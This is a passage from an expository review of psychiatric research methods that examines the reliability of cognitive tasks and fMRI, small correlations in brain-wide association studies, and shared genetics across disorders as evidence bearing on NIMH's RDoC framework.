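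Experimenters have favoured tasks like these because nearly everyone shows the effect to a similar degree, which makes it easy to demonstrate in a small sample but makes the tasks poor at ranking individuals. Subtracting one condition's reaction time from the other's reduces reliability further. In the first group, reaction times in the two flanker conditions had ICCs of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between them had an ICC of only 0.40. People who are fast in one condition tend to be fast in the other, so subtracting removes much of the real variation between people and leaves the measurement error.

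A sample that mixed patients with healthy people might vary more and give higher ICCs, although Hedge and colleagues found their students about as variable as earlier samples from the general population. They also point out that a task with a low ICC can still reveal a difference between two groups if the difference is large enough. This helps explain how a task could work well in studies comparing depressed patients with controls but fail when used to measure individuals.

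### The same problem in the scanner

Brain imaging researchers borrowed many of their tasks from this experimental tradition. In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) pooled 90 small experiments in which people repeated a task in a scanner. The average ICC was 0.40 where researchers had reported every ICC they calculated and 0.71 where they had reported only those above some cutoff, so selective reporting had made the method look much more reliable than it was.

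Some of those experiments used old scanners, so Elliott and colleagues also examined 11 common tasks in two newer datasets, with 45 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large American imaging study, and 20 from the Dunedin study. Every task activated its target brain region on average across the group, but the ICCs for activity in those regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. The average thickness of the cortex, measured in the same people, had ICCs of about 0.95, so the scanners were not at fault. Elliott and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about any single task from such small samples, and they note that no single figure can describe every fMRI measure.

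A task can measure behaviour reliably even when scans taken during it are less reliable. In *The YOUth cohort study* (2020), adults' performance on a task of withholding responses had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.85, while the ICCs for brain activity during the task averaged 0.44 for one comparison of conditions and 0.52 for another.

A low ICC can also mean that people really changed between sessions. For example, a person's response to reward may depend on how they slept the night before. A scan that detected such changes could still show whether a drug had acted on the brain that afternoon, but it would be of little use for forecasting the course of an illness over years.

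### What unreliability does to a correlation

Unreliable measures make real links look weaker than they are. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called attenuation, more than a century ago:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose activity in a circuit truly correlates with a symptom at 0.30, the scan has a reliability of 0.40, and the symptom questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80. The expected observed correlation is then 0.30 × √(0.40 × 0.80), or about 0.17, and the shared variance drops from 9% to about 3%. Even if the circuit and symptom correlated perfectly, the expected observed correlation would be only about 0.57.

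A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the observed correlation of 0.17 but would not bring it closer to the true correlation of 0.30. Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This correction is useful for theory, but it doesn't help a clinician who has one noisy scan of one patient.

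### How far better testing helps

The obvious remedy is to measure people for longer. If errors are independent from one session to the next, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k sessions:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one scanning session has a reliability of 0.40, combining two would raise it to 0.57 and combining four would raise it to 0.73. Reaching the 0.80 wanted for clinical use would take six sessions, assuming the patient neither changes nor gets used to the task.

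Behavioural tasks are easy to repeat, so researchers can make them more reliable by adding trials. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) tested more than 250 people on a battery of tasks over several days. Reliability rose with the number of trials, at different rates for different tasks, so researchers can now estimate how long each task must be. Adding trials on one day may not be enough, however, because measuring a stable trait can require data from more than one session.

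Redesigning a task can be more efficient than lengthening it. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) changed the flanker and Stroop tasks so that people had to pay attention to the conflicting information. The redesigned tasks gave reliable estimates of individual differences in under 100 trials each, whereas Hedge and colleagues had used 720.

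Computational modelling is the other main hope, and NIMH has made it a priority for new tasks. Estimates of the learning rate described earlier have varied in reliability. *EMOTICOM* (2016), which evaluates a battery of emotional and social tasks, reports ICCs of 0.15 for learning from wins and −0.27 for learning from losses, so the learning rates ranked people no more consistently than chance. But *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (2022) found adequate reliability for both the model's estimates and the raw behaviour in a task where the better option changes partway through. The reliability of a learning rate evidently depends on how it is measured, so researchers have to check each version.

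There is less to report for scans. Elliott and colleagues suggest using patterns of activity across the whole brain instead of single regions. Longer scans make measures of connectivity between regions more reliable, but Elliott and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that more data per person would also make measures of activity during tasks more reliable.

### NIMH's search for tasks

NIMH defined the constructs before it looked for standard measures of them. In April 2016, about five years after the first RDoC workshop, it brought together researchers from 34 institutions to recommend two to four tasks for each construct. NIMH's *Behavioral Assessment Methods for RDoC Constructs* (2016) reports that every subgroup encountered "the absence of psychometric data". Many of the tasks they recommended had no norms for judging whether a score was unusual, and laboratories ran the same task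 in different ways.

The group recommended several tasks for reward learning, including the Probabilistic Reward Task, but no laboratory task for sustained threat, the state of someone who lives with danger for months. It recommended sad film clips for loss, while acknowledging that these produce only an analogue of loss. The subgroup for negative valence thought some of the definitions were unsuited to laboratory measurement, and its members had been told not to spend the meeting revisiting those definitions.

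TestMyBrain's *Design Consulting for RDoC Field Test Battery Report* (2018), written for NIMH, found very few good brief tests of positive and negative valence and called this a major barrier to any classification that depends on testing large numbers of people. In 2018, nine years after RDoC began, NIMH called on researchers to improve existing tasks or develop new ones, according to Morris and colleagues.

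### Whether different measures of a construct agree

Peng, Knotts and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Identify Robust Latent Variables of Positive or Negative Valence Processing*, tested whether measures from several of RDoC's units of analysis agreed. They recruited 225 adults with impairing anxiety or depression, who completed nine questionnaires, viewed emotional pictures and worked for as long as they could at a frustrating drawing task, while the researchers recorded heart rate. In the scanner, the participants learned to expect an unpleasant event and played for money.

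If positive and negative valence are dimensions on which people differ, a statistical analysis should find factors that combine several kinds of measurement. Among the 118 people with complete data, Peng and colleagues found 11 factors, each limited to one kind of measurement within one task. When they analysed the drawing task separately, in a larger group, one factor included both heart rate and persistence, but it accounted for 89% of the variation in heart rate and only 0.2% in persistence.

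The study's method sets weak links to zero, and other analyses of the same data suggested that some weak links exist. Attenuation could also hide a link, because in a sample of 118, a true correlation of 0.30 that appears as 0.17 would fail the usual test of statistical significance more often than not. The study is therefore good evidence against strong agreement between the measures, but it can't rule out modest agreement.

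Poor reliability probably does not explain all of the disagreement. Hedge and colleagues corrected for it when they compared tasks meant to measure control over one's responses. The correlation between go/no-go errors and stop-signal times rose from 0.52 to 0.90, which suggests the two tasks measure nearly the same thing. But the correlation between the Stroop and flanker slowing effects rose only from 0.14 to 0.25, and the flanker effect still correlated negatively with stop-signal times, so someone with good control on one task could easily have poor control on another.

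*Psychometric Properties and Validation of the EMOTICOM Test Battery* (2019), a Danish study, found that tasks in the same domain correlated too weakly to support the battery's division into domains. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg and colleagues, 2019) found that self-regulation questionnaires were much more reliable (average ICC 0.80) than tasks (0.45), and that the two kinds of measure formed separate clusters.

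The questionnaires and the tasks may both be accurate, since people report on a questionnaire how they behave in ordinary life, while a task records a few minutes of performance under instructions. But if both are accurate, a single row of the matrix covers at least two different things, and a researcher who finds that a treatment affects one can't assume it affects the other.

### Testing the domains against brain activity

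*A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (Quah, Jo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether RDoC's domains match how brain activity varies across tasks. It uses 84 maps of brain activity from 19 studies with 6,192 healthy participants. Each map shows a group's average activity across 347 brain regions during one task. If the domains are right, the maps for two reward tasks should resemble each other more than either resembles the map for a social task.

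The researchers compared models that explain the similarities among maps by a few underlying patterns, or factors. One model had a factor for each RDoC domain. Another had eight factors that an algorithm derived from the maps themselves. They then made a bifactor version of each model, which adds one general factor shared by all the tasks:

activity in a region = general loading × general factor + specific loading × specific factor + error

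The loadings measure how strongly a map reflects each factor. Quah and colleagues built the models on 37 maps, chosen to balance the domains, and tested them on the other 47. The data-driven bifactor model fitted best on most measures in both sets. The result on the 47 new maps is stronger evidence, because a model derived from data should fit those data better than one that a committee wrote in advance.

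Some domains fit the data worse than others. The sensorimotor maps fell on a single data-driven factor, and the social maps and positive valence maps each mostly fell on one factor too. The cognitive maps split across several factors, including separate ones for attention and working memory. The negative valence maps were scattered. Arousal went untested because the collection had no maps for it.

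The case for adding a general domain to RDoC, as Quah and colleagues suggest, is weaker. Their general factor consisted largely of activity in visual and motor regions, and the only two maps that did not load on it came from tasks in which people pressed a button after hearing a sound. The factor may partly reflect how many scanner tasks involve looking at a screen. On the original 37 maps, the data-driven model without a general factor also did better once the researchers penalised complexity.

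Group averages from healthy people can't show whether the domains describe differences between individuals. *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*, by Quah, Madsen and colleagues, partly addressed this by fitting a separate model to each of 741 healthy adults. The data-driven models again fitted better than the RDoC models, but neither kind fitted well. In the first of two cohorts, the data-driven models averaged 0.16 and the RDoC models 0.21 on an error index that researchers usually want below about 0.08. *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, an expanded version by Quah, Pirzada and colleagues, adds people with ADHD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. The severity of their symptoms was related to the data-driven patterns, but more weakly or not at all to the RDoC domains. This is a more serious problem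 for RDoC than a poor fit, because NIMH wanted the domains for understanding illness.

### Fitting existing symptom scales to the domains

Researchers could save years of work if they could re-sort the symptom ratings from past drug trials by RDoC domain. Citrome, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2022) tried this with five common rating scales for depression, anxiety and psychosis, at a meeting funded by the drug companies Otsuka and Lundbeck. Ten experts independently assigned 101 items to domains and reached consensus on only 42. Consensus required at least half of the experts to choose the same domain, and that domain to have a clear lead over the next choice.

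After discussion, the experts agreed on a main domain for 92 items, but they thought most items belonged to more than one. Reported sadness, for example, could be a response to loss, which is negative valence, or a failure to respond to good events, which is positive valence. Items that seemed similar ended up in different domains because different scales worded them differently. The experts relied on their judgment and used no patient data, so a statistical analysis might sort the items more cleanly. But they could not agree on a domain for suicide, and they found none for general bodily symptoms, for which they proposed adding a new domain to the matrix.

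## Population brain imaging: how strong the links between brain and symptoms are

Noisy scans make a link between a circuit and a symptom look weaker than it is. But better scans would help RDoC only if the true links are strong enough to matter, and researchers have now estimated many of these links in tens of thousands of people. They usually run a brain-wide association study (BWAS), in which they scan a large group, extract thousands of brain features from each scan, and correlate every feature with a trait or symptom. The design fits RDoC well because it places everyone on the same scale, without having to separate patients from healthy people.

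One common feature is the thickness of the cortex at a given spot. Another is functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, usually measured while the person lies in the scanner without a task. Dividing the brain into 394 regions gives 77,421 pairs, so studying a single symptom can mean calculating that many correlations.

Researchers usually call a correlation significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. By that standard, about 3,900 of the 77,421 pairs of brain regions would pass even if connectivity had nothing to do with the symptom. The simplest way to reduce these false positives, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each pair to about one in 1.5 million.

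### What the largest datasets show

For years most of these studies were tiny. As Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues reported in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), the median sample in OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain scans, was 23 people in 2021. Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, which helps explain why. Small studies often found correlations above 0.2, and Marek and colleagues checked whether links that strong appear in three much larger datasets:

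| Dataset | People | Ages | Resting scan per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, US | 11,874 | 9–10 | 20 minutes |
| Human Connectome Project, US | 1,200 | 22–35 | 60 minutes |
| UK Biobank | 35,735 | 40–69 | 6 minutes |

Their main analysis used the 3,928 ABCD children who had kept still enough for a clean scan. They correlated cortical thickness and connectivity with 41 measures, including cognitive tests and a checklist of emotional and behavioural problems, which produced about 11 million correlations. The median absolute correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in a separate half of the sample was 0.16, with crystallised intelligence (vocabulary and reading) rather than a symptom. In *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging*, Marek and Laumann (2024)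 put the strongest links with mental health symptoms in these children at about 0.10.

Unreliable measurement can't explain all of this. Cortical thickness and the problem checklist both have reliabilities above 0.9, yet thickness had weaker links than connectivity, which is much less reliable. The children's age doesn't seem to explain it either. When Marek and colleagues compared samples of 900 from each dataset, the strongest 1% of correlations between connectivity and cognitive ability began at 0.11 in ABCD, 0.12 in the Connectome Project and 0.09 in the Biobank. These values are higher than 0.06 because correlations vary more in smaller samples. But cognitive ability was the measure all three datasets shared, so the researchers' evidence on symptoms comes mainly from children.

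In a newer and broader analysis, *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging*, Noble, Shearer and colleagues (2026) ran 63 studies in seven datasets with 52,979 people and corrected the results for the extra scatter that sampling error adds. In a typical study of a cognitive or psychiatric measure, more than 99% of the effects were equivalent to a correlation below about 0.10.

### How many people a study needs

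Power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when the link is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At the 5% level, the approximate number of people they need is:

n = (2.80 / atanh r)² + 3

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. The function atanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, converts correlations to a scale on which sampling error follows a bell curve of known width. It hardly changes small correlations; for example, atanh 0.10 is 0.1003.

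A study therefore needs about 780 people to detect a correlation of 0.10 and about 2,180 to detect one of 0.06. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Correcting for many tests raises both figures, because a correlation must be further from zero to pass a stricter threshold. With 77,421 tests, 1.96 becomes 4.98 and 2.80 becomes 5.82. A study then needs about 3,400 people to detect a correlation of 0.10 and about 9,400 to detect one of 0.06. Marek and colleagues arrived at similar sample sizes for the strongest 1% of their links: 2,200 people without the correction and 9,500 with it.

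### Why small studies report large links

Suppose the true correlation between a brain measure and a symptom is 0.10, and 1,000 research teams each test it in 25 people. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant. About 68 teams will find one that large by chance, with an average of about 0.47, and about 8 more will find a significant correlation in the wrong direction. The rest will find nothing significant. The average over all 1,000 teams is close to the true 0.10, but if journals publish only the significant results in the expected direction, readers will think the link is nearly five times as strong as it is. If each team had tested 780 people instead, about 800 teams would have found the link, with an average correlation of about 0.11.

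A stricter significance threshold makes the exaggeration worse. After a Bonferroni correction for 77,421 tests, a correlation in a sample of 25 people must reach roughly 0.8 to be significant, so a small study that guards against false positives can report only very large correlations.

Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, demonstrated the problem with real scans. They used body mass index because its link with brain structure is unusually strong. Across all 3,401 people, the spot with the strongest link had a correlation of −0.19. In random samples of 25, correlations at that spot ranged from −0.73 to +0.60. At another spot with no link at all, body mass index appeared to explain as much as 43% of the variation in some samples.

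Even hundreds of people may be too few to measure these links accurately. The strongest correlation Marek and Laumann found between brain connectivity and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was 0.21 among 900 people in the Connectome Project, 0.12 among 3,928 in ABCD and 0.07 among 32,572 in the Biobank. The Biobank's short scans are less reliable, but that alone would only have reduced 0.21 to about 0.15.

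Most researchers in the field still use small samples. In *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker (2026) reviewed 515 studies from 2024 relating brain measures to psychological differences. Of the 399 that seem to have collected new data, half had 80 participants or fewer, and only two had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10. Yet 96% of the 515 reported at least one significant link. Only 26 mentioned a preregistration, a plan that researchers file in advance so that they can't choose their analysis after seeing the results, and 12 of those confirmed a link they had predicted. The search terms leaned towards personality and intelligence, so clinical research may differ somewhat.

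### How often a link turns up again

Marek and colleagues also measured how often a significant link in one sample was significant again in a second sample of the same size. About 5% of links replicated at the uncorrected 5% level when each sample had fewer than 500 people, and 25% did when each had 1,964. A study of 1,000 people missed at least three quarters of the links that were significant in the full group, and half of the links it found looked at least twice as strong as they were.

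Some of Marek and colleagues' estimates of how often links between brain and symptoms replicate were probably too optimistic. Nobody can recruit thousands of fresh samples, so they treated the children they had as the whole population, drew random samples from them, and counted how often a sample reproduced a link from the full group. But some links in the full group arise by chance, and these tend to reappear in samples drawn from the same children.

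Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, tested this method on a simulated group of 1,000 people with 1,225 brain measures that had no relation to behaviour. When they drew samples as large as the full group, the method estimated power at 63%, when the correct figure was 5%. The bias largely disappeared when the samples were at most a tenth of that size.

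This matters for one of the more encouraging figures in the original paper, a statistical power of about 68% with all 3,928 ABCD children after correction for multiple tests. The same method gave a power of only about 1% for samples of 4,000 from the much larger Biobank, where it should be more accurate. Burns and colleagues concluded that replicating links between single brain features and behaviour generally takes tens of thousands of people. I would treat that as a rough figure, because the Biobank's less reliable scans probably explain part of the difference in power between the two datasets, and Burns and colleagues' simulations ignored reliability.

 

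The sample-size formula doesn't depend on this method. If the true correlation is 0.03, it gives about 37,600 people after correction.

### Combining many brain features

The figures so far come from testing one brain feature at a time. A multivariate model instead predicts a person's score from a weighted sum of many features. Marek and colleagues found that this raised the best correlation with crystallised intelligence from 0.16 to 0.39. But a model with so many weights can fit the quirks of the people used to build it. On average, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.46 in those people and at 0.17 in new ones.

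Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that the 0.46 was not a proper estimate. Researchers normally use cross-validation, in which they build the model on part of the sample, test it on the rest, and repeat this with different parts. When Spisak and colleagues did this with the Connectome Project data, the estimates were no longer inflated on average. With a different type of model, they also got replicable results from samples of 75 to 500 people for five of six measures. However, the six measures were age and five cognitive measures, and did not include any psychiatric symptoms.

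In a reply to Spisak and colleagues, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran the same code on the larger and more diverse ABCD sample. They tested 64 combinations of a brain measure and a cognitive or mental health measure. With 1,000 people to build each model, 31% of the combinations replicated, compared with 14% with 500 people and none with 75. They concluded that studies of complex mental health outcomes need more than 1,000 people.

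They also doubted that cross-validation is enough in practice. In a competition to identify autism from brain scans, researchers' cross-validated results kept improving the longer they worked with the data, but the models with the best cross-validated results did worse on scans the organisers had held back. Models can also fail in a different population. In one case, models built on data from white Americans worked poorly for African Americans, and vice versa.

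The exchange shows that a strong enough link will replicate in a modest sample, so studies do not always need thousands of participants. This helps RDoC only a little, because symptoms have so far been among the harder things to predict from brain scans.

Noble and colleagues are more hopeful, and calculate that 100 people or fewer are enough to detect multivariate effects for psychological measures. But detecting such an effect shows only that some pattern in the brain is related to the measure. A clinician would need the same pattern to work in new patients, and Noble and colleagues point out that two studies can find patterns of the same overall strength that look quite different, or even opposite.

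### Choosing whom to scan, and for how long

Researchers can also make a link easier to detect by choosing participants differently. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, using 77,695 scans from 63 datasets and further analyses of ABCD and the Biobank. A random sample consists mostly of people near the average, whose scans give little information about whether high scorers differ from low scorers. A researcher could instead give thousands of people a cheap online questionnaire and scan mainly those with very high or very low scores.

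Sampling more people from the extremes typically made effects about 1.4 times as large. If it raised a correlation from 0.06 to 0.084, the formula would give a required sample of about 1,110 people instead of 2,180. The relationship between brain and symptom stays the same, so the larger correlation describes only the unusual sample. Researchers can reweight the results to estimate the correlation in the general population. The method can also backfire if both very high and very low scorers differ from everyone in the middle.

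Scanning each person for longer is another option. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, studied the trade-off between scan time and number of people for 76 measures in nine datasets. For scans of up to about 20 minutes, doubling the scan time improved prediction nearly as much as doubling the number of people. Beyond that, adding people helped more than lengthening scans. In the Connectome Project, for example, a model built on 200 people with 14-minute scans predicted cognitive ability with a correlation of 0.33. Extending the scans to 58 minutes raised this to 0.40, while scanning 700 people for 14 minutes each raised it to 0.45.

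Longer scans can still be better value, because each new participant costs money to recruit and test. With a budget of $1 million, a scanner at $500 an hour and $500 in other costs per person, the best scan length was 34.5 minutes. At that length the budget covers about 1,270 people, compared with about 1,710 for ten-minute scans. Ooi and colleagues found that, across all their scenarios, 30-minute scans were the most economical and cost 22% less than ten-minute scans for the same accuracy.

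These savings apply to measures that scans can predict at least modestly. In the two main datasets, Ooi and colleagues excluded 44 of 96 measures because the correlation between predicted and actual scores never exceeded 0.1. A longer scan gives a better estimate of a person's connectivity, but it can't make connectivity a good predictor of a symptom that is barely related to it.

### A replicable link and a useful one

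With enough people, researchers can be almost certain that a correlation of 0.06 is real, but it accounts for only 0.36% of the variation in symptoms. Even the strongest links that Marek and Laumann found between the brain and symptoms account for about 1%.

If a link between brain and symptoms takes thousands of people to detect, it is probably too weak to tell a doctor much about one patient. Kotikalapudi, Kincses and colleagues (2025) make this argument from their own results in *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*. They used diffusion imaging, which traces the brain's wiring from the movement of water, to predict 58 measures in the Connectome Project. Models for 21 of the measures replicated with 425 people or fewer. They estimated that any model needing more people would explain less than about 2% of the variation.

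They also found that links with brain wiring replicated for half of the stable traits, such as cognitive ability and physical strength, but for only 19% of the measures that change quickly, such as emotional states. Brain wiring changes slowly, so it is unlikely to track a mood that lifts within weeks. Many psychiatric symptoms come and go, so a single scan of wiring may be the wrong tool for studying them, however many people researchers recruit.

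Weak links can still be scientifically useful, because many of them in the same network might point researchers towards a mechanism, and only a large sample can reveal them. A weak correlation also does not mean that a circuit would be a poor target for treatment. The correlation reflects existing differences between people, and a drug might have a large effect on a circuit that varies little between them. Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether it does.

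### What the design cannot show

A correlation across people doesn't show that the brain feature causes the symptom. The symptom might change the brain, for example by keeping someone inactive for months, or something else might affect both. Marek and Laumann give an example using a questionnaire about how strongly people respond to threat and reward. Models that predicted the answers from connectivity did poorly when the researchers built them only on children who slept well. They did better when the group included children who had trouble falling or staying asleep. The models may therefore have picked up signs of poor sleep and not of the trait itself. (Adding these children may also have widened the range of answers, so sleep isn't the only possible explanation.)

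Differences between people may also be a poor guide to changes within one person. In the ABCD data, Kang and colleagues found that children with different amounts of grey matter tended to differ on cognitive and other measures, but that a change in a child's score was only weakly related to a change in that child's grey matter. Adding repeat scans to a standard analysis could even weaken the result, because common statistical models average the effects between people with those within each person. Scanning many people once therefore can't show whether a brain measure would change as a patient recovers, which a doctor monitoring treatment would need to know.

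Marek and colleagues recommend studying the same people repeatedly, or changing something and measuring the result, because such studies often find larger effects. Noble and colleagues found that fewer than 25 people can be enough to detect some of the strongest changes in brain activity when a person switches from one task to another. However, these changes within a person do not explain why one person is more depressed than another.

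A weak correlation across a whole population can hide a strong effect in a few people. Suppose that 2% of people have a fault that raises both the activity of a circuit and their symptom score by two standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 98% of the others. If activity and symptoms are unrelated in everyone else, the correlation across the population is only about 0.07. A brain-wide association study would find only a tiny link, even though the fault was the main reason those people were ill. The large datasets are therefore strong evidence against the idea that any single measured brain feature explains much of the ordinary variation in symptoms, but weak evidence against rare disorders with a distinct biology. To find those disorders, researchers would have to recruit patients with severe or unusual illness, because general population samples include few of them.

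## Genetic and symptom-survey studies: what different disorders share

The case for RDoC rests partly on the claim that DSM categories don't match the underlying biology. Genetic studies test this claim better than large brain-imaging studies, which have noisy measurements and few seriously ill participants. A DNA test gives practically the same result every time, and geneticists have collected samples from more than a million people with psychiatric diagnoses.

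### How geneticists compare two disorders

People commonly differ by a single chemical letter at millions of places in the human genome. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) compares people who have a disorder with people who don't, and tests at each place whether one letter is more common among those with the disorder. Children tend to inherit neighbouring letters together, so several million tests amount to about a million independent ones. Geneticists apply a Bonferroni correction for this number of tests, accepting a link only if chance would produce one at least that strong less than once in 20 million tries. They call a stretch of DNA containing such a link a "locus".

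Suppose a letter makes up 30% of the copies in controls and 31.5% in cases. Each copy then raises the odds of illness by about 7%, and a study would need some 28,000 cases and as many controls to have even a 50% chance of finding it. Most of the known links are about this weak. As *Schizophrenia polygenic risk scores in youth mental health* explains, the genetic risk for a mental disorder comes from hundreds or thousands of common variants with small effects, sometimes along with rarer and stronger ones, whereas a single gene causes Huntington's disease. Geneticists add up the common variants in a polygenic score:

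polygenic score = (weight 1 × copies of risk letter 1) + (weight 2 × copies of risk letter 2) + …

Each weight is the logarithm of the odds ratio, so the letter in the example has a weight of 0.07 and adds 0.14 to the score of someone with two copies.

Common-variant heritability limits how well such a score can predict illness. Anttila and Bulik-Sullivan (2018), in *Analysis of shared heritability in common disorders of the brain*, define it as the share of the variation between people that the best possible score of this kind could explain. Family studies, which also capture rare variants, put total heritability at about 30% for major depression and 60% or more for schizophrenia, according to *Transdiagnostic prevention in youth mental health, Part I*. Even a perfect polygenic score would therefore leave most of the variation in depression unexplained.

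The genetic correlation between two disorders is the correlation between their best possible scores. Researchers can estimate it without finding anyone who has both disorders. In the usual method, LD score regression, they take each variant's association with one disorder and multiply it by its association with the other. If the disorders share genetic risk, these products tend to be positive. They also tend to be larger for variants that people inherit along with many neighbours, since such a variant stands in for more DNA that might matter. The slope of this relationship gives the genetic covariance, and then:

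genetic correlation = genetic covariance / √(heritability of one disorder × heritability of the other)

A genetic correlation of 0.70 between two disorders means that about half of the genetic variation in one (0.70 squared) goes along with genetic variation in the other, not that they share 70% of their genes. The correlation is an average over the whole genome, so variants that raise the risk of both disorders can cancel out variants that raise the risk of one and lower the risk of the other.

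### What the large studies found

In Anttila and Bulik-Sullivan's paper, the Brainstorm Consortium pooled results on 25 psychiatric and neurological disorders. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, major depression, anxiety disorders and ADHD had an average genetic correlation of 0.40 with one another. The average between a psychiatric and a neurological disorder was only 0.03. Migraine was the main exception, as its correlation with depression was 0.32. The samples for autism, PTSD and Tourette syndrome were too small to show whether these disorders are less genetically correlated with the rest.

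The genetic correlations therefore supported the traditional border between psychiatry and neurology but weakened the case for many of the borders within psychiatry. For example, people with Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia can become psychotic, but Alzheimer's had little or no genetic correlation with other brain disorders.

Lee and Anttila (2019), in *Genomic Relationships, Novel Loci, and Pleiotropic Mechanisms across Eight Psychiatric Disorders*, found three overlapping factors in the correlations. The first consisted mainly of anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), with Tourette syndrome more weakly attached. The second covered major depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, and the third covered autism, ADHD, Tourette syndrome and major depression. Of the 146 individual variants that passed the threshold, 109 appeared to affect at least two disorders and 23 at least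 four. Eleven loci had opposite effects on different disorders. One of them had opposite effects on bipolar disorder and major depression, which clinicians group together as mood disorders.

*Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (Grotzinger and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, found five factors. One combines schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and another, called internalizing, combines major depression, anxiety and PTSD. The disorders within each of these two factors had very few loci of their own.

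| Study | Disorders | Cases | Genetic factors | Genetic variance explained | Shared loci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anttila and Bulik-Sullivan | 25, of which 10 psychiatric | 265,218 | not estimated | – | not estimated |
| Lee and Anttila | 8 | 232,964 | 3 | 51% | 109 |
| Grotzinger and colleagues | 14 | 1,056,201 | 5 | about 66% on average | 238 |

These groups cut across the chapters of DSM-5. The manual puts schizophrenia and bipolar disorder in separate chapters, and spreads depression, anxiety and PTSD over three more. Anorexia, OCD and Tourette syndrome are also in three different chapters. But the results don't support removing all the divisions between disorders. Five factors fitted the 14 disorders better than a single factor would, and on average the five left about a third of a disorder's genetic variance unexplained.

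The percentages in the table also refer only to genetic variance from common variants. If common variants explain 10% of the variation in who develops a disorder, factors that account for 66% of that genetic variance explain less than 7% of the total variation.

### Misdiagnosis and the choice of partners

Researchers recruited most of these patients by symptom category. In Lee and Anttila's data, the bipolar cases met DSM or ICD criteria, while some of the depression cases had only reported their own symptoms or treatment. Such samples can show that two categories share risk, but they are poorly suited to finding a distinct disorder within one category, because the analysis treats everyone with the diagnosis as the same kind of case. Lee and Anttila suspect that depression belonged to two of their factors because the diagnosis mixes different conditions.

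Wrong diagnoses can also create a genetic correlation where none exists. Suppose two equally heritable disorders have unrelated genetic causes, and a fraction m of the patients in each sample really have the other disorder. Then:

apparent genetic correlation = 2m(1 − m) / (1 − 2m(1 − m))

If two disorders have no true genetic correlation but 10% of each sample is misdiagnosed, the apparent correlation is 0.22. An apparent correlation of 0.40 requires about 17% misdiagnosis, and 0.70, the value Lee and Anttila found for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, requires about 29%. These figures are consistent with earlier work cited by Anttila and Bulik-Sullivan, which found that misdiagnosis rates of 15 to 30% can produce a false correlation. In their own calculations for the disorders they studied, up to 79% of patients would have needed a wrong diagnosis for misdiagnosis alone to produce the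 observed correlations, and they concluded that realistic error rates have little effect.

That is convincing for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, but less so for depression and anxiety. *Shared genetic architecture of cortical morphology and psychiatric disorders* reports a genetic correlation of 0.91 between depression and anxiety, but clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed poorly on both diagnoses, and many patients have both. A depressed patient who also has an anxiety disorder brings the genetic risk for anxiety into the depression sample, much as a misdiagnosed patient would. Lee and Anttila report that fewer than 2% of cases appeared in more than one of their datasets (excluding customers of the testing company 23andMe), but a person counted only once could still have had a second disorder.

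People's choice of partners can have a similar effect. If people prone to one disorder tend to have children with people prone to another, their children inherit both kinds of risk, and the two become correlated even if no variant affects both. Suppose two disorders are each 50% heritable and share no causes, and that one partner's liability to the first correlates at 0.2 with the other partner's liability to the second. The genetic correlation in their children would be about 0.05, and it would rise towards about 0.1 over later generations if the pattern continued. Cross-trait mating of this strength could explain much of the weaker genetic correlations but not one of 0.70.

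### The general psychopathology factor

Symptom surveys had already suggested that disorders overlap. In the 1990s, Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and their colleagues analysed ten common disorders in the Dunedin cohort. They rejected a model with a single factor for all ten disorders and found two correlated factors instead. The internalizing factor included depression, anxiety and phobias, and the externalizing factor included conduct problems and substance dependence.

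They returned to the question when the cohort reached 38, this time including psychotic symptoms. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, their own account of the research, reports that the new data gave three factors, the third being thought disorder, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 between them. They tried to fit a general factor above the three, but the calculation failed to reach a solution. Another group then published a different kind of model, which the Dunedin team adopted. In 2014 they named its general factor p, after the g factor in intelligence research.

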